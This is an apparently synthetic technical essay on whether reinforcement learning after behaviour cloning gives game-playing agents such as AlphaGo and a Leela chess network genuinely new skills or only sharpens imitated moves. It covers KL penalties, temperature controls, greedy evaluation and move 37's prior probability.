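# Testing whether reinforcement learning gave a game agent new skills or sharpened what it had imitated

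## Imitation, reinforcement learning and two kinds of improvement

Many game-playing programs learn in two stages. A neural network first learns to predict the moves in a collection of recorded games, a method called behaviour cloning. The network then plays games itself, and a training algorithm adjusts it to win more often or collect more points, which is called reinforcement learning (RL). The network usually plays better after RL. It may have acquired a skill it lacked before, or it may only choose more reliably among moves it already made some of the time.

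AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, went through both stages, as Silver, Huang and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. They trained a network on 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, where people play Go online, to give a high probability to the move the human expert had chosen. Such a network is a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible move in each position. The cloned policy, or clone, predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time on positions it had not trained on. The team then copied the clone's weights into a second network and had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. This RL policy won more than 80% of its games against the clone when neither used search.

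Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, review evidence that networks trained on expert human games in chess and Go play well below the experts they copy. This leaves room for reinforcement learning to improve on imitation, but imitation is still a good place to start. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) cites an agent for the board game Diplomacy that did better against human-like opponents when its training started from a network that imitated human play than when it started from scratch.

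The recorded player can be a search program instead of a human. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) starts from a chess network trained to reproduce how often a tree search visited each move. This changes what the clone's probabilities mean. A 5% move in a clone of human play is one that a few people chose, whereas in a clone of a search program it is one that the search visited some of the time, perhaps before rejecting it.

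### One position with three moves

Suppose human players reached a certain position in a hundred recorded games and chose move A 70 times, move B 25 times and move C 5 times. Cloning maximises the average log-probability of the recorded moves, so the best policy under this objective plays A with probability 0.70, B with 0.25 and C with 0.05. Real positions seldom recur, so a network has to generalise from similar ones. Suppose also that this is the last decision that matters, and that playing A wins 30% of the time, B 50% and C 90%. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, the clone scores an average of 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.38.

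AlphaGo's training used a policy gradient, the simplest form of RL for this purpose. The program draws a move from its policy and plays the game out. If it wins, it changes its weights to make that move more likely, and if it loses, to make it less likely. Averaged over many games, the push on each move's score is the move's probability times its win rate minus the policy's overall win rate. The push is −0.056 for A, +0.030 for B and +0.026 for C. C is by far the best move, but it gets a smaller push than B because the policy rarely tries it. If the clone had given C one chance in a million, the push would be about half a millionth. Miłosz and colleagues make the general point that the update credits only sampled moves.

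### The best policy under reward and a penalty

Developers often add a penalty that grows as the RL policy departs from the clone. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, had one; according to Jacob and colleagues, its purpose was to help exploration and keep a variety of strategies alive. The usual measure of departure is the KL divergence. For two policies P and Q in the same position,

D(P‖Q) = sum over moves a of P(a) × ln( P(a) / Q(a) ),

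in units called nats. It is zero when the two policies agree exactly and positive otherwise. The training goal then becomes expected reward minus β × D(RL policy‖clone), where β sets the price of departing.

This problem has an exact solution, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, state for language models. It holds equally for moves on a board:

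best policy(a) = clone(a) × exp( reward(a) / β ) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Substituting the formula into the training goal turns the goal into β ln Z − β × D(policy‖best policy). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is never negative, so the goal is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only at the best policy itself. The result is older than its use in language models: *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the same form to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007.

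Here is the formula applied to the three moves.

| Move | Win rate | Clone | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.2 | Best policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| Overall win rate | | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

The order of the moves stays the same under a heavy penalty but reverses completely under a light one. C overtakes A once the difference in their rewards, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of the ratio of A's clone probability to C's. Here that happens when β is below about 0.23. But if the clone had given C a probability of exactly zero, C would stay at zero for every β, because the formula only multiplies the clone's probabilities.

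Most games have many moves and a reward only at the end, so the exponent can't rely on an immediate reward. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a many-step version that uses each move's long-run value instead, computed by looking ahead over the ways the clone itself might continue. That paper deals with text generation, and in a game the calculation must also average over the opponent's replies. A brilliant first move therefore gets a low value if the clone almost never finds the follow-up, unless β is very small.

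The arithmetic is simplest for a puzzle in which only the agent's choices vary and the outcome is a win or a loss. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the formula then multiplies the probability of every successful line by the same factor, so the proportions among those lines stay the same. At β = 0.1, a clone that wins once in a thousand tries becomes a policy that wins about 96% of the time, while a clone that wins once in a billion becomes one that wins about once in 45,000. The outcome therefore depends steeply on the clone's initial win rate, but the formula doesn't mark a point where sharpening stops and new skill starts.

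Korbak and colleagues point out that, without a penalty, the ideal policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward option, however little the clone gave it. In practice, training still starts from the clone, and the policy learns only from what it tries. In the chess experiments of Miłosz and colleagues, the two RL policies held close to the clone by a penalty corrected none of the 390 puzzle positions in which the clone had given the right move a probability below 0.05. Those runs lasted only two thousand training steps, so the result covers short, penalised runs and may not hold for longer ones.

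### Turning a policy into moves, and comparing two policies

A policy assigns a probability to each possible move, and the program then has to pick one. In sampled play, it draws each move at random according to these probabilities. In greedy play, it always takes the most likely move. A setting called temperature, written T, adjusts play between these two methods. The program raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 the policy is unchanged, and as T approaches zero, sampled play approaches greedy play.

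Changing the temperature adds no information about reward and cannot change the order of the moves. At T = 0.5 the clone in the example plays A with probability 0.88, B with 0.11 and C with less than 0.01. Played greedily, it always chooses A and wins 30% of the time, compared with 38% when it samples. Lowering the temperature helps when the clone's most likely move is also the best one. Jacob and colleagues note that the weakest of the Maia chess networks, clones of amateur players on the website Lichess, seem to beat the people they imitate at low temperature, because the players' individual mistakes average out. Anyone comparing a clone with an RL policy therefore has to state how each chose its moves, which in the case of AlphaGo's 80% was by sampling.

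The KL divergence also needs care because it depends on the order of the two policies. For the β = 0.2 policy in the table, it is 0.68 nats with the RL policy first and 0.47 with the clone first. The gap is far larger for a policy that always plays A. With that policy first, the divergence is only ln(1/0.70), or 0.36 nats, but with the clone first it is infinite, because the policy never plays two moves that the clone sometimes made. Putting the RL policy first, as the formula above does, gives the reverse KL divergence, which heavily penalizes adding moves the clone rarely or never made and only lightly penalizes dropping moves it often made. Putting the clone first gives the forward KL divergence, which does the opposite.

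Researchers have not settled how much the choice matters in training. Jacob and colleagues, who used both directions for search, did not find it critical. Miłosz and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in playing strength between the two, but the policy trained with the clone first kept more probability on the solutions to the hardest puzzles.

### Why "zero probability" is a poor test

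Defining a new skill as behaviour to which the clone gave zero probability is nearly useless for most networks. AlphaGo's clone, like most others, ends in a softmax, a function that turns the network's scores into probabilities and gives every legal move a probability above zero. Under that definition, no RL policy trained from such a clone could count as having learned a new skill. Exact zeros appear mainly where a designer restricts the moves a program can consider. For example, the Diplomacy program of Jacob and colleagues considers at most 30 likely actions per player on each turn, and its search cannot choose any other action.

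Wu and colleagues ask instead whether success is likely enough to appear within a fixed number of attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, which researchers call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. A clone that plays C with probability 0.05 has a 0.64 probability of playing it at least once in twenty tries, and will almost certainly play it in a hundred. If it plays C with probability one in a million, the chance of seeing C even once in 8,192 tries is less than 1%. After 8,192 attempts without a success, one can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 0.00037, or one in 2,700.

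The number of attempts allowed has to be feasible in practice. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that with an astronomical number of attempts, even uniform random guessing would find a correct answer.

On this basis, sharpening means moving probability towards behaviour the clone already produced at a practical rate. A new skill means success that the clone does not reach within a stated budget of attempts, by a route it does not produce at a practical rate. Both definitions depend on the budget, since the clone would probably miss move C in five attempts but almost surely find it in a hundred.

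### Three meanings of "new"

People who say that an RL agent did something new can mean quite different things, and each calls for its own test.

They may mean that no recorded player made the move, as commentators often do when they discuss AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol. A search through the recordings settles that, but it shows little about the clone, because a network generalises and may give a high probability to a move that nobody played in that exact position.

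They may mean that the clone practically never makes the move, whether or not the recordings contain it. The direct test is to look up the move's prior probability, the probability the clone gave it before RL began. Lowering the clone's temperature is also useful, because it shows how much of the gain comes from playing the clone's most probable moves more consistently.

Or they may mean that every move is familiar but the clone never completes the sequence. Looking up moves one at a time would miss this. A clone that finds the right move 70% of the time at each of twenty steps gets through all twenty in about 0.08% of attempts. In Miłosz and colleagues' clone of a search program, the typical probability of playing out a complete solution was 0.915 for a mate in one and 0.161 for a mate in five. To test for this case, researchers can give the clone many attempts at the whole task and test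 the parts separately. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that some of the apparently new successes of language models after RL arise this way, with training joining steps that were each only partly reliable.

The remaining tests are not tied to any one of these meanings. The KL divergence measures how far the policy moved, but not whether it improved. Probes are small models trained to read information from a network's internal activations. They are used to look for latent competence, which is skill that the network has but does not show in its ordinary output. Probes matter most when the clone fails every test of its play.

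### What the answer is worth to a developer

If RL mostly sharpened the clone, a developer may be able to get much of the gain with less compute by lowering the temperature or, where the game allows retries, by sampling several lines of play and keeping the best. If the clone has the component skills but rarely combines them, more RL is reasonable because it can reinforce the few successes. If the clone never produces the behaviour within any practical number of attempts, more RL of the same kind has little to reinforce, and better demonstrations or a deliberate method of exploration look more promising.

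The evidence for preferring demonstrations in that last case comes mostly from language models. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's answers could add reasoning patterns that RL had not added. Wu and colleagues compared supervised training with RL, using the same starting model and the same mathematics data. On one benchmark, Minerva, RL scored 40.8% with a single attempt, compared with 36.0% for supervised training. With 256 attempts, supervised training led by 66.9% to 55.2%.

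A result from chess is a reason for caution in applying this to games. Miłosz and colleagues also trained their clone directly on puzzle solutions. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, about three times the largest gain from any of their RL runs, but its playing strength fell by about 258 Elo points, enough that it would score roughly one point in five against the original clone. It had learned to find tactics in positions someone else had selected, whereas in a whole game the player has to reach most positions by itself.

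## The first control: sharpen the clone without training it

Reinforcement learning usually concentrates a policy on fewer moves. Lowering the clone's temperature has much the same effect without training. An evaluator who plays a sampled RL policy against a sampled clone may therefore credit training with a gain that a lower temperature would have produced.

### Running the control

1. Play the clone against a fixed set of opponents at several temperatures, for example 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and then greedily.
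2. Play the RL policy against the same opponents at the same settings.
3. Pick the best setting for each policy.
4. Play a new match between the two policies, each at its best setting, and credit to training only the margin that remains.

The last match has to be new because the best of six noisy results is partly luck. It also has to be long because, if there are no draws, 1,000 games between nearly equal players measure the score to within about 3 percentage points, while 200 games measure it only to within about 7. Two greedy players repeat the same game whenever they start from the same position, so the tester has to supply varied openings and let each policy play both sides of every one.

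The control works because temperature cannot reorder moves, which takes one line to prove:

if p(a) > p(b), then p(a)^(1/T) > p(b)^(1/T) for every T > 0, and dividing both by the same total keeps the inequality.

The proof still holds if the temperature varies between positions, as long as it is the same for every move within a position. If two policies have the same most likely move in every position, they play identically when both are greedy. Any difference in performance between two greedy policies must therefore come from positions where training changed the top move. No temperature could change the clone's top move, but the change needn't be a new skill, since the new top move may have been the clone's close second choice.

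The control can also increase the improvement attributed to training. In the three-move example of the previous section, the clone's best setting between T = 1 and greedy play is T = 1, where it wins 38% of the time. The policy trained with β = 0.2 wins 61% when it samples and 90% when it plays greedily, because C is now its most likely move. The margin is 52 points when each policy uses its best setting, compared with 23 when both sample. With β = 1, A is still the most likely move after training, so greedy play wins only 30%, and the margin at the best settings is 3 points.

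### Clones that beat the players they copied

The case for this control rests largely on *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which used no reinforcement learning. The researchers trained three transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next character in written records of human chess games from Lichess. The first was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. Each network had 50 million parameters and received only the moves and results, not the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board.

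The team then played each network at temperatures from 0.001, which is practically greedy, up to 1.5. Each network played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At temperature 0.001, the first two networks reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player in their data. They were stronger than those players only at low temperatures, and the third network did not surpass the players in its data.

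These ratings depend on a chain of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues rated Stockfish by playing it against the Maia networks on Lichess, with an uncertainty of about 45 to 59 points, then rated their own networks against Stockfish. Ratings can also vary widely with the opponents. Miłosz and colleagues cite a chess network that earned 2895 against people online and 2299 in a tournament of engines. The first network's lead of about 500 points over its best teachers is therefore more secure than the second's lead of 200.

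To see where the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the first network had played at temperature 0.001. For each move, they sampled 100 alternatives at T = 1 from the same position and compared Stockfish's estimates of the chance of winning. The low temperature raised that chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points, from 37.8% to just under 40%. The gains were uneven, exceeding 5 points in some positions, which is consistent with the common view that weak players play reasonably for a while and then blunder at a critical moment. Even at the low temperature, the network matched Stockfish's first choice only 29.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% at T = 1.

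### The majority vote

Zhang and colleagues explain the result as a vote among the recorded players. Suppose two players face a position with one good move. Each finds it 40% of the time and otherwise makes one particular blunder, which is different for each player. A clone of both gives the good move a probability of 0.40 and each blunder 0.30, so it always makes the good move when it plays greedily, even though both players usually blunder.

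The proofs assume a perfect clone, unlimited data and players who contribute equally in every position. Under these assumptions, the clone's policy is the plain average of the players' policies. A policy's expected reward is the sum of each move's reward times its probability, so the expected reward of a clone sampled at T = 1 is the average of the players' expected rewards. That average can't exceed the best player's expected reward, so the clone can't outperform the best player at T = 1.

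Lowering the temperature removes this cap, because the clone's reward then approaches that of greedy play. It follows that every sufficiently low temperature beats the best player if, and only if, the greedy clone does. (Their temperature formula exponentiates the probabilities instead of raising them to a power, but it keeps the same order and has the same limit.)

Two special cases show when the greedy clone wins. In one, the clone imitates a single player who usually makes the best move and sometimes a random one. The random moves spread over all the options, so the best move remains the most common and the greedy clone plays perfectly.

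In the other case, each player is perfect in one kind of position and plays at random elsewhere. For example, there might be ten such specialists, ten equally common kinds of position, and 20 legal moves in each position, one of which is best. In any position, one specialist always plays the best move and the other nine each play it one time in twenty, so the clone gives it a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145 and gives each other move 0.045. The sampled clone therefore finds the best move 14.5% of the time, as often as each specialist does over all ten kinds of position, while the greedy clone finds it every time because it always plays the most probable move.

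The vote works only when the players make different mistakes. If most of them share a mistake, greedy play makes it in every game, as the clone in the three-move example does when it always chooses A. Zhang and colleagues think a lack of variety limited their third network. They measured how widely players spread their choices in about 3,000 positions that occurred more than 100 times in each collection of games. The spread was largest among players rated up to 1000 and smallest among players rated up to 1500. They hypothesize that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors.

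That evidence is thin because it comes from only three networks, and positions that recur so often are mostly from openings and endgames. The first two networks also levelled off at about the same rating, possibly because a network of this size can learn only so much chess from written moves.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the vote in a setting where they controlled every error. They invented a large set of facts and simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of them and made independent errors on the rest. They then trained a small language model on text from all the experts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At T = 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

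Abreu and colleagues also describe a way for a clone to beat its teachers without lowering the temperature. It requires the better player in each kind of position to supply more of the examples. For two players a and b, let g be each one's share of the examples of a position and r each one's reward there. The sampled clone then earns

g(a)r(a) + g(b)r(b) = ½[r(a) + r(b)] + ½[g(a) − g(b)][r(a) − r(b)].

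Averaged over positions, the first term cannot exceed the better player's result, so the clone can beat both players only if the second term is positive on average. In a real game this could happen when strong players steer towards positions they understand. The sampled clone may therefore be stronger than the best recorded player, so the tester has to measure the clone's strength at every setting, including T = 1.

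Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors, and say it gives no evidence of solutions a human expert could not have devised. If someone had run RL on the first network and its sampled play had risen to 1500, the rise alone would not have been evidence of a new skill.

### A chess network before and after self-play

Miłosz and colleagues tested an RL policy in both kinds of play in chess. Their clone of a search program is a 191-million-parameter network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. It chooses a move by evaluating the position once, without searching. They thought RL might improve the clone for two reasons. First, how often a search visits a move is only a rough guide to how well the move works for a player who cannot search afterwards. Second, a player without search reaches different positions from the ones in the training games.

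They trained copies of the clone by self-play for 2,000 steps. Each step used one position from each of 1,024 games in progress, for about two million positions in all. The network also predicts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. After each move, the algorithm compared the expected result with the prediction from before the move, and made the move more likely if the expected result had improved.

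The runs differed in the term used to keep the policy trying different moves. One group had no such term. A second had an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over all legal moves, good or bad. The other two had KL penalties for departing from the clone, one in the reverse direction (RL policy first) and one in the forward direction (clone first). The team tried five strengths of each term, from 0.0001 to 1.

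The team ran every version in self-play both at a fixed temperature of T = 1 and at an adaptive temperature equal to the entropy of the forecast, −Σ p ln p over win, draw and loss. This entropy is 0 when the forecast puts all the probability on one result and about 1.1 when all three results are equally likely. In one endgame with a forced win, the clone gave 68.7% to the checkmating move and 26.6% to a check that did not mate. The forecast put nearly all the probability on one result, so the temperature fell to 0.008 and the mating move's probability rose to almost 100%. In a balanced opening position the temperature was 0.89, which left the policy almost unchanged.

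Miłosz and colleagues then held separate tournaments for sampled and greedy play. The table gives ratings in Elo points relative to the clone, which is set to zero in each tournament. In sampled play, the fixed-temperature runs sampled at T = 1 and the others at their adaptive temperature. The entropy-bonus and KL runs all used a strength of 0.01.

| Policy | Temperature in sampled play | Sampled play | Greedy play |
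|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | Fixed, T = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clone | Adaptive | +361 | 0 |
| RL, no extra term | Fixed | +660 | −0.5 |
| RL, no extra term | Adaptive | +671 | +9.8 |
| RL, entropy bonus | Fixed | +357 | −119 |
| RL, entropy bonus | Adaptive | +476 | −5.8 |
| RL, reverse KL | Fixed | +585 | +9.6 |
| RL, reverse KL | Adaptive | +657 | +16.2 |
| RL, forward KL | Fixed | +501 | +16.6 |
| RL, forward KL | Adaptive | +602 | +11.7 |

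An Elo difference of d points predicts a score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 671 points predicts a score of about 98%, a lead of 361 points about 89%, and a lead of 17 points about 52%. The forward-KL policy with the 16.6-point lead also played 1,000 greedy games directly against the clone and scored 52%, with 361 wins, 318 draws and 321 losses.

In sampled play, the best RL policy is still 310 points ahead of the clone at its adaptive temperature, a lead that predicts a score of about 86%. This gap may come from sharpening rather than learning, because the adaptive rule sharpens the clone's choices only in positions whose result already looks settled and leaves them fairly random in the others. When every policy plays greedily, the RL policy is only 9.8 points ahead.

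The greedy clone did not play in the sampled tournament, but its rating there can be estimated from the two policies trained without an extra term. Both had become almost deterministic, so sampling barely changed how they played. One rated 671 in the sampled tournament and 9.8 points above the clone in greedy play. The other rated 660 and 0.5 points below the clone. Adjusting for these differences suggests that the greedy clone would have rated about 660 in the sampled tournament. The estimate is rough, because Elo differences depend on the field and the sampled ratings are uncertain by about 30 points, but it implies that greedy play alone would have given the clone nearly all of the largest gain.

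The run with the entropy bonus at fixed temperature gained 357 points in sampled play, but its greedy play became 119 points weaker. A developer who tested only by sampling would have called the run a success and missed that its first choices had become worse.

Even the small greedy gains are uncertain. The 16.6-point lead has an uncertainty of 8.3 points and is the largest of many results, so some of it is probably luck. The team trained each version only once, and the stated uncertainty doesn't cover how much a repeated run might differ. Training did improve some of the network's first choices. In the forward-KL run with adaptive temperature, greedy accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on a set of 100,000 puzzles and from 77.2% to 81.4% on checkmates in four moves. No change in temperature could have produced those gains. They don't show how much probability the clone had already given to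 the newly found moves, and they led to little improvement in whole games.

An improvement can survive this control. Jacob and colleagues added tree search to clones of human chess and Go players and found that it greatly improved their play at a temperature of 1. When they lowered the temperature to 0.3 for the players with and without search, those with search won about as often as before. Their advantage came from search during play, without further training.

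### AlphaGo's match between policy networks

The 80% win rate of AlphaGo's RL policy against its clone corresponds to a lead of at least 241 Elo points. Silver and colleagues say that the RL policy sampled its moves, and the clone presumably did too, though they don't say so. The sampling is easily lost in retelling. The textbook *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) says the RL policy always played its most probable move when it scored 85% against the Go program Pachi, a result reported in the same passage of the AlphaGo paper.

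Sharpening could therefore account for a large part of the 80%. The chess clone gained 361 points from an adaptive temperature alone, more than AlphaGo's minimum lead. This shows only that an effect of this size is possible, since the two networks played different games and imitated different kinds of player.

Inside the full AlphaGo program, where a tree search uses the policy to decide which moves to examine, the clone worked better than the stronger RL policy. Silver and colleagues suggest that this was because people choose a varied range of promising moves, whereas RL optimises for the single best one, as one would expect if training had sharpened the policy. But AlphaGo's RL stage covered 1.28 million complete games (10,000 batches of 128), compared with two million single positions in the chess study, so it had far more opportunity to change which move the policy ranked first.

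The games against Pachi don't settle the question either. Silver and colleagues compare the RL policy's 85% win rate with the 11% achieved by a network from previous work that was trained only by imitation. A table at the end of the paper shows that AlphaGo's own clone, playing without search, won 55% of its games against Pachi, even though Pachi ran 400,000 simulations per move, compared with 100,000 against the RL policy. The gap between the clone and the RL policy is therefore much smaller than the one between 11% and 85%, and part of it may come from the weaker opponent. The paper doesn't state how the clone chose its moves in those games.

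A greedy match from varied openings would have distinguished between the explanations. If the RL policy had still won about 80%, its advantage would have come from positions where it ranked a different move first. A result near 50% would have meant that most of the sampled advantage came from choosing its top-ranked moves more consistently. A second match, between the greedy clone and the sampled RL policy, would have shown how much of the deficit the clone could recover without training. The team used the clone at a temperature of 0.67 in the full program, but they report no match between the two policies at that setting.

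### Where greedy play misleads

In games with hidden information, opponents can exploit a predictable player. For example, a clone that plays rock 36% of the time and paper and scissors 32% each will always choose rock when played greedily. An opponent that chooses at random will not expose this weakness, but one that notices the pattern will play paper and win every round. So the greedy setting can look harmless in a test against fixed opponents and still be very easy to beat.

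This problem is severe in Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) points out that an opponent who knows a deterministic player's strategy can predict every hidden move and is in effect playing ordinary chess. In one opening position in the paper, White gains almost a pawn on average by mixing a frequent knight move with an occasional queen move, because Black has no single reply that meets both threats. The paper's program therefore keeps some randomness in its play.

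Always taking the likeliest action is less risky in poker, where researchers call it purification. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) reviews work in which purification and similar methods consistently improved results. In one program for limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, removing some of the unlikely actions even reduced what a perfectly adapted opponent could win. *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games* (2021) calculated the best deterministic strategies for several endgames of no-limit hold'em, and found that they kept at least 98.26% of the game's value. The greedy version of a trained policy isn't optimised in this way, though, and may do much worse.

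In such games the tester should treat greedy play as one more setting and not assume it is the strongest. At least one opponent should adapt to each policy, such as a program trained to beat that policy at the setting under test.

In long games, greedy play can also trap an agent in a loop, even without an opponent. If the agent chooses its action only from what it currently sees, and the game responds the same way each time, then returning to an earlier situation makes it repeat the same actions forever. For example, an agent collecting items in a maze might walk into a wall until time runs out. If the clone gives a 10% probability to the one move that leads away and 90% to the move into the wall, sampling at T = 1 gets it out within 50 attempts 99.5% of the time. At T = 0.5 the probability of escape falls to 1.2% per attempt, and under greedy play it is zero.

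Chess limits this problem because its rules end games that repeat. The network Miłosz and colleagues used also receives the last seven positions and repetition markers, and they scored any game that reached 512 single moves as a draw. In a game without such rules, a greedy clone may get stuck in a loop that RL later removes. The greedy comparison would then show a large gain from training, even though a little randomness would have freed the clone just as well. Testers can detect this by recording how many games reach the time limit at each temperature, and by testing low temperatures such as 0.1 and 0.3 alongside greedy play.

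## The probability the clone gave to the later move

A greedy match shows whether training changed the moves a policy ranks first, but not how probable the clone had made those moves. After the chess training by Miłosz and colleagues, greedy play solved more puzzles, but the clone might have given the newly found moves a probability of 40% or of one in a million. A tester can find out by evaluating the clone once on each position, which gives the probability of every legal move, including moves too rare to turn up in play.

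### Looking up a move and a line

1. Choose the positions before seeing any of the clone's probabilities, for example from games between the two policies or from a puzzle collection.
2. Let both policies choose greedily in each position, and keep the positions where they disagree.
3. Use an independent judge, such as a known solution or a strong engine with plenty of time, to mark where the RL policy's move is better and where it is worse.
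4. Record the clone's probability for the RL policy's move at T = 1, and the move's rank in the clone's list.
5. Where a move works only with the right follow-up, multiply the clone's probabilities for all of the player's own moves along the winning line, keeping the opponent's replies fixed.

The worse moves belong in the record because they show how often training switched the agent's choice between closely matched moves without any benefit. In Go, a further precaution is to average the clone's probability for a move over the board's eight rotations and reflections, since a network can give the same move a different probability in each. Silver and colleagues averaged the output of AlphaGo's clone this way when they measured its accuracy.

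If the clone gave a move probability p, a tester needs about 0.693/p draws from the clone for an even chance of seeing that move at least once. That is 14 draws for a move at 5%, 69 for a move at 1%, and about 6,900 for a move at 1 in 10,000. For a 95% chance of seeing that last move, the tester needs about 30,000 draws.

A line can be rare even when none of its moves is. If the clone gives each of ten moves a probability of 0.5, the probability of the whole line is their product, 1 in 1,024. A test should report each move's rank along with this product, because a line made up only of the clone's first choices can have the same product as a line that includes one close second choice. A greedy clone, which always plays its first choice, would play the first line every time and never play the second.

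The product can also underestimate the clone's chance of success, because it covers only one exact sequence. The clone may win by playing the same moves in a different order or by choosing other winning moves. A hundred different winning sequences, each with a probability of 1 in 1,024, give it a success rate of nearly 10%. Miłosz and colleagues partly correct for this by adding the probabilities of all the winning moves at each step. In tasks with thousands of small actions, such as smelting iron in Minecraft, the probability of one exact sequence is almost no guide to the clone's success rate.

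### Averaging over many lines

Miłosz and colleagues calculated this product, which they call the solution probability, for their clone of a search program and for the RL policies. Averaging it over many puzzles takes some care because the result depends on the kind of mean used. In their example, three puzzles have solution probabilities of 0.9, 0.899 and 0.001. The ordinary mean is 0.600, but the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and converts back, is only 0.093 because the one very low probability pulls it down.

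The table shows results for forced checkmates and for 20,000 hard puzzles, rated 2400 or higher on Lichess. All the RL policies were trained at the adaptive temperature, and the extra terms had a strength of 0.01. The columns give geometric means except where marked.

| Policy | Mate in 1 | Mate in 3 | Mate in 5 | Hard puzzles | Hard puzzles, ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 0.915 | 0.615 | 0.161 | 0.199 | 0.302 |
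| RL, no extra term | 0.993 | 0.492 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.600 |
| RL, entropy bonus | 0.399 | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.103 | 0.381 |
| RL, reverse KL | 0.978 | 0.721 | 0.126 | 0.178 | 0.569 |
| RL, forward KL | 0.954 | 0.712 | 0.169 | 0.236 | 0.526 |

On the hard puzzles, RL without an extra term doubled the arithmetic mean of the probabilities given to the solutions but cut their geometric mean to a twentieth. This happened because the policy now gave many solutions a probability near one and others a probability near zero. Reporting only one of the averages could therefore make the policy look much better or much worse than its clone.

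The policy trained with an entropy bonus still found almost every mate in one when played greedily, but its chance of sampling the mating move had fallen from 0.915 to 0.399. The mating move was still the most likely one, but by a smaller margin. A tester who compares solution probabilities should therefore also report greedy accuracy.

### The source of move 37's "one in ten thousand"

The best-known prior probability in games is the one for AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading Go players, in March 2016. *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37*, a 2016 report from Seoul, claims that the machine knew the move would make no sense to people and played it anyway. Such accounts rest on a single number from Google, which wrote just after the match that, based on its data, the move had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human".

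That first-hand statement is the one to cite. The scientific paper on AlphaGo cannot be the source, since it came out in January 2016, before the match, and describes the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page now gives the figure as a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used". That wording doesn't mention a human, so a reader can easily mistake the figure for the probability that AlphaGo itself would play the move.

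Google did not say which network produced the number, but the wording suggests it was one of AlphaGo's two policies for predicting human moves. One was the clone. The other was a much faster and cruder policy for playing games out to the end, which picked the expert's move only 24.2% of the time. The January paper shows the clone's move probabilities for a position from an informal game with Fan Hui, so the team had already used the clone to get this kind of number.

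The version that played Lee was built on the same plan. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* describes it as similar to its predecessor in most respects, with larger networks and longer training. It is therefore fairly safe to infer that the figure came from that version's clone of human play.

### How AlphaGo came to play the move

The clone only guided AlphaGo's tree search, which simulated a long series of continuations from the current position. In each simulation, the program followed the move a with the highest value of

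Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to a).

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations so far that included the move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P(a) is the clone's prior probability for the move, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the clone rated highly or that the search has rarely tried. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits.

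If all moves look equally good so far, the constant and the square root cancel out of the comparison, and the search tries a move with prior 0.0001 only after every other move a has about P(a)/0.0001 visits. By then, a move with prior 0.5 has about 5,000 visits, and all the moves together have about 10,000.

After that, the prior matters very little. After 10,000 simulations, the bonus of the move with prior 0.5 has shrunk to 0.5 × 100 / 5,001, or about 0.01 times c. If the rare move's average result stays higher by more than this, nearly all further simulations go through it, and after about 5,000 more it has the most visits. The version that played Fan Hui also extended its search whenever the most visited move and the move with the best average result differed, which gives a good move found late more time to become the most visited.

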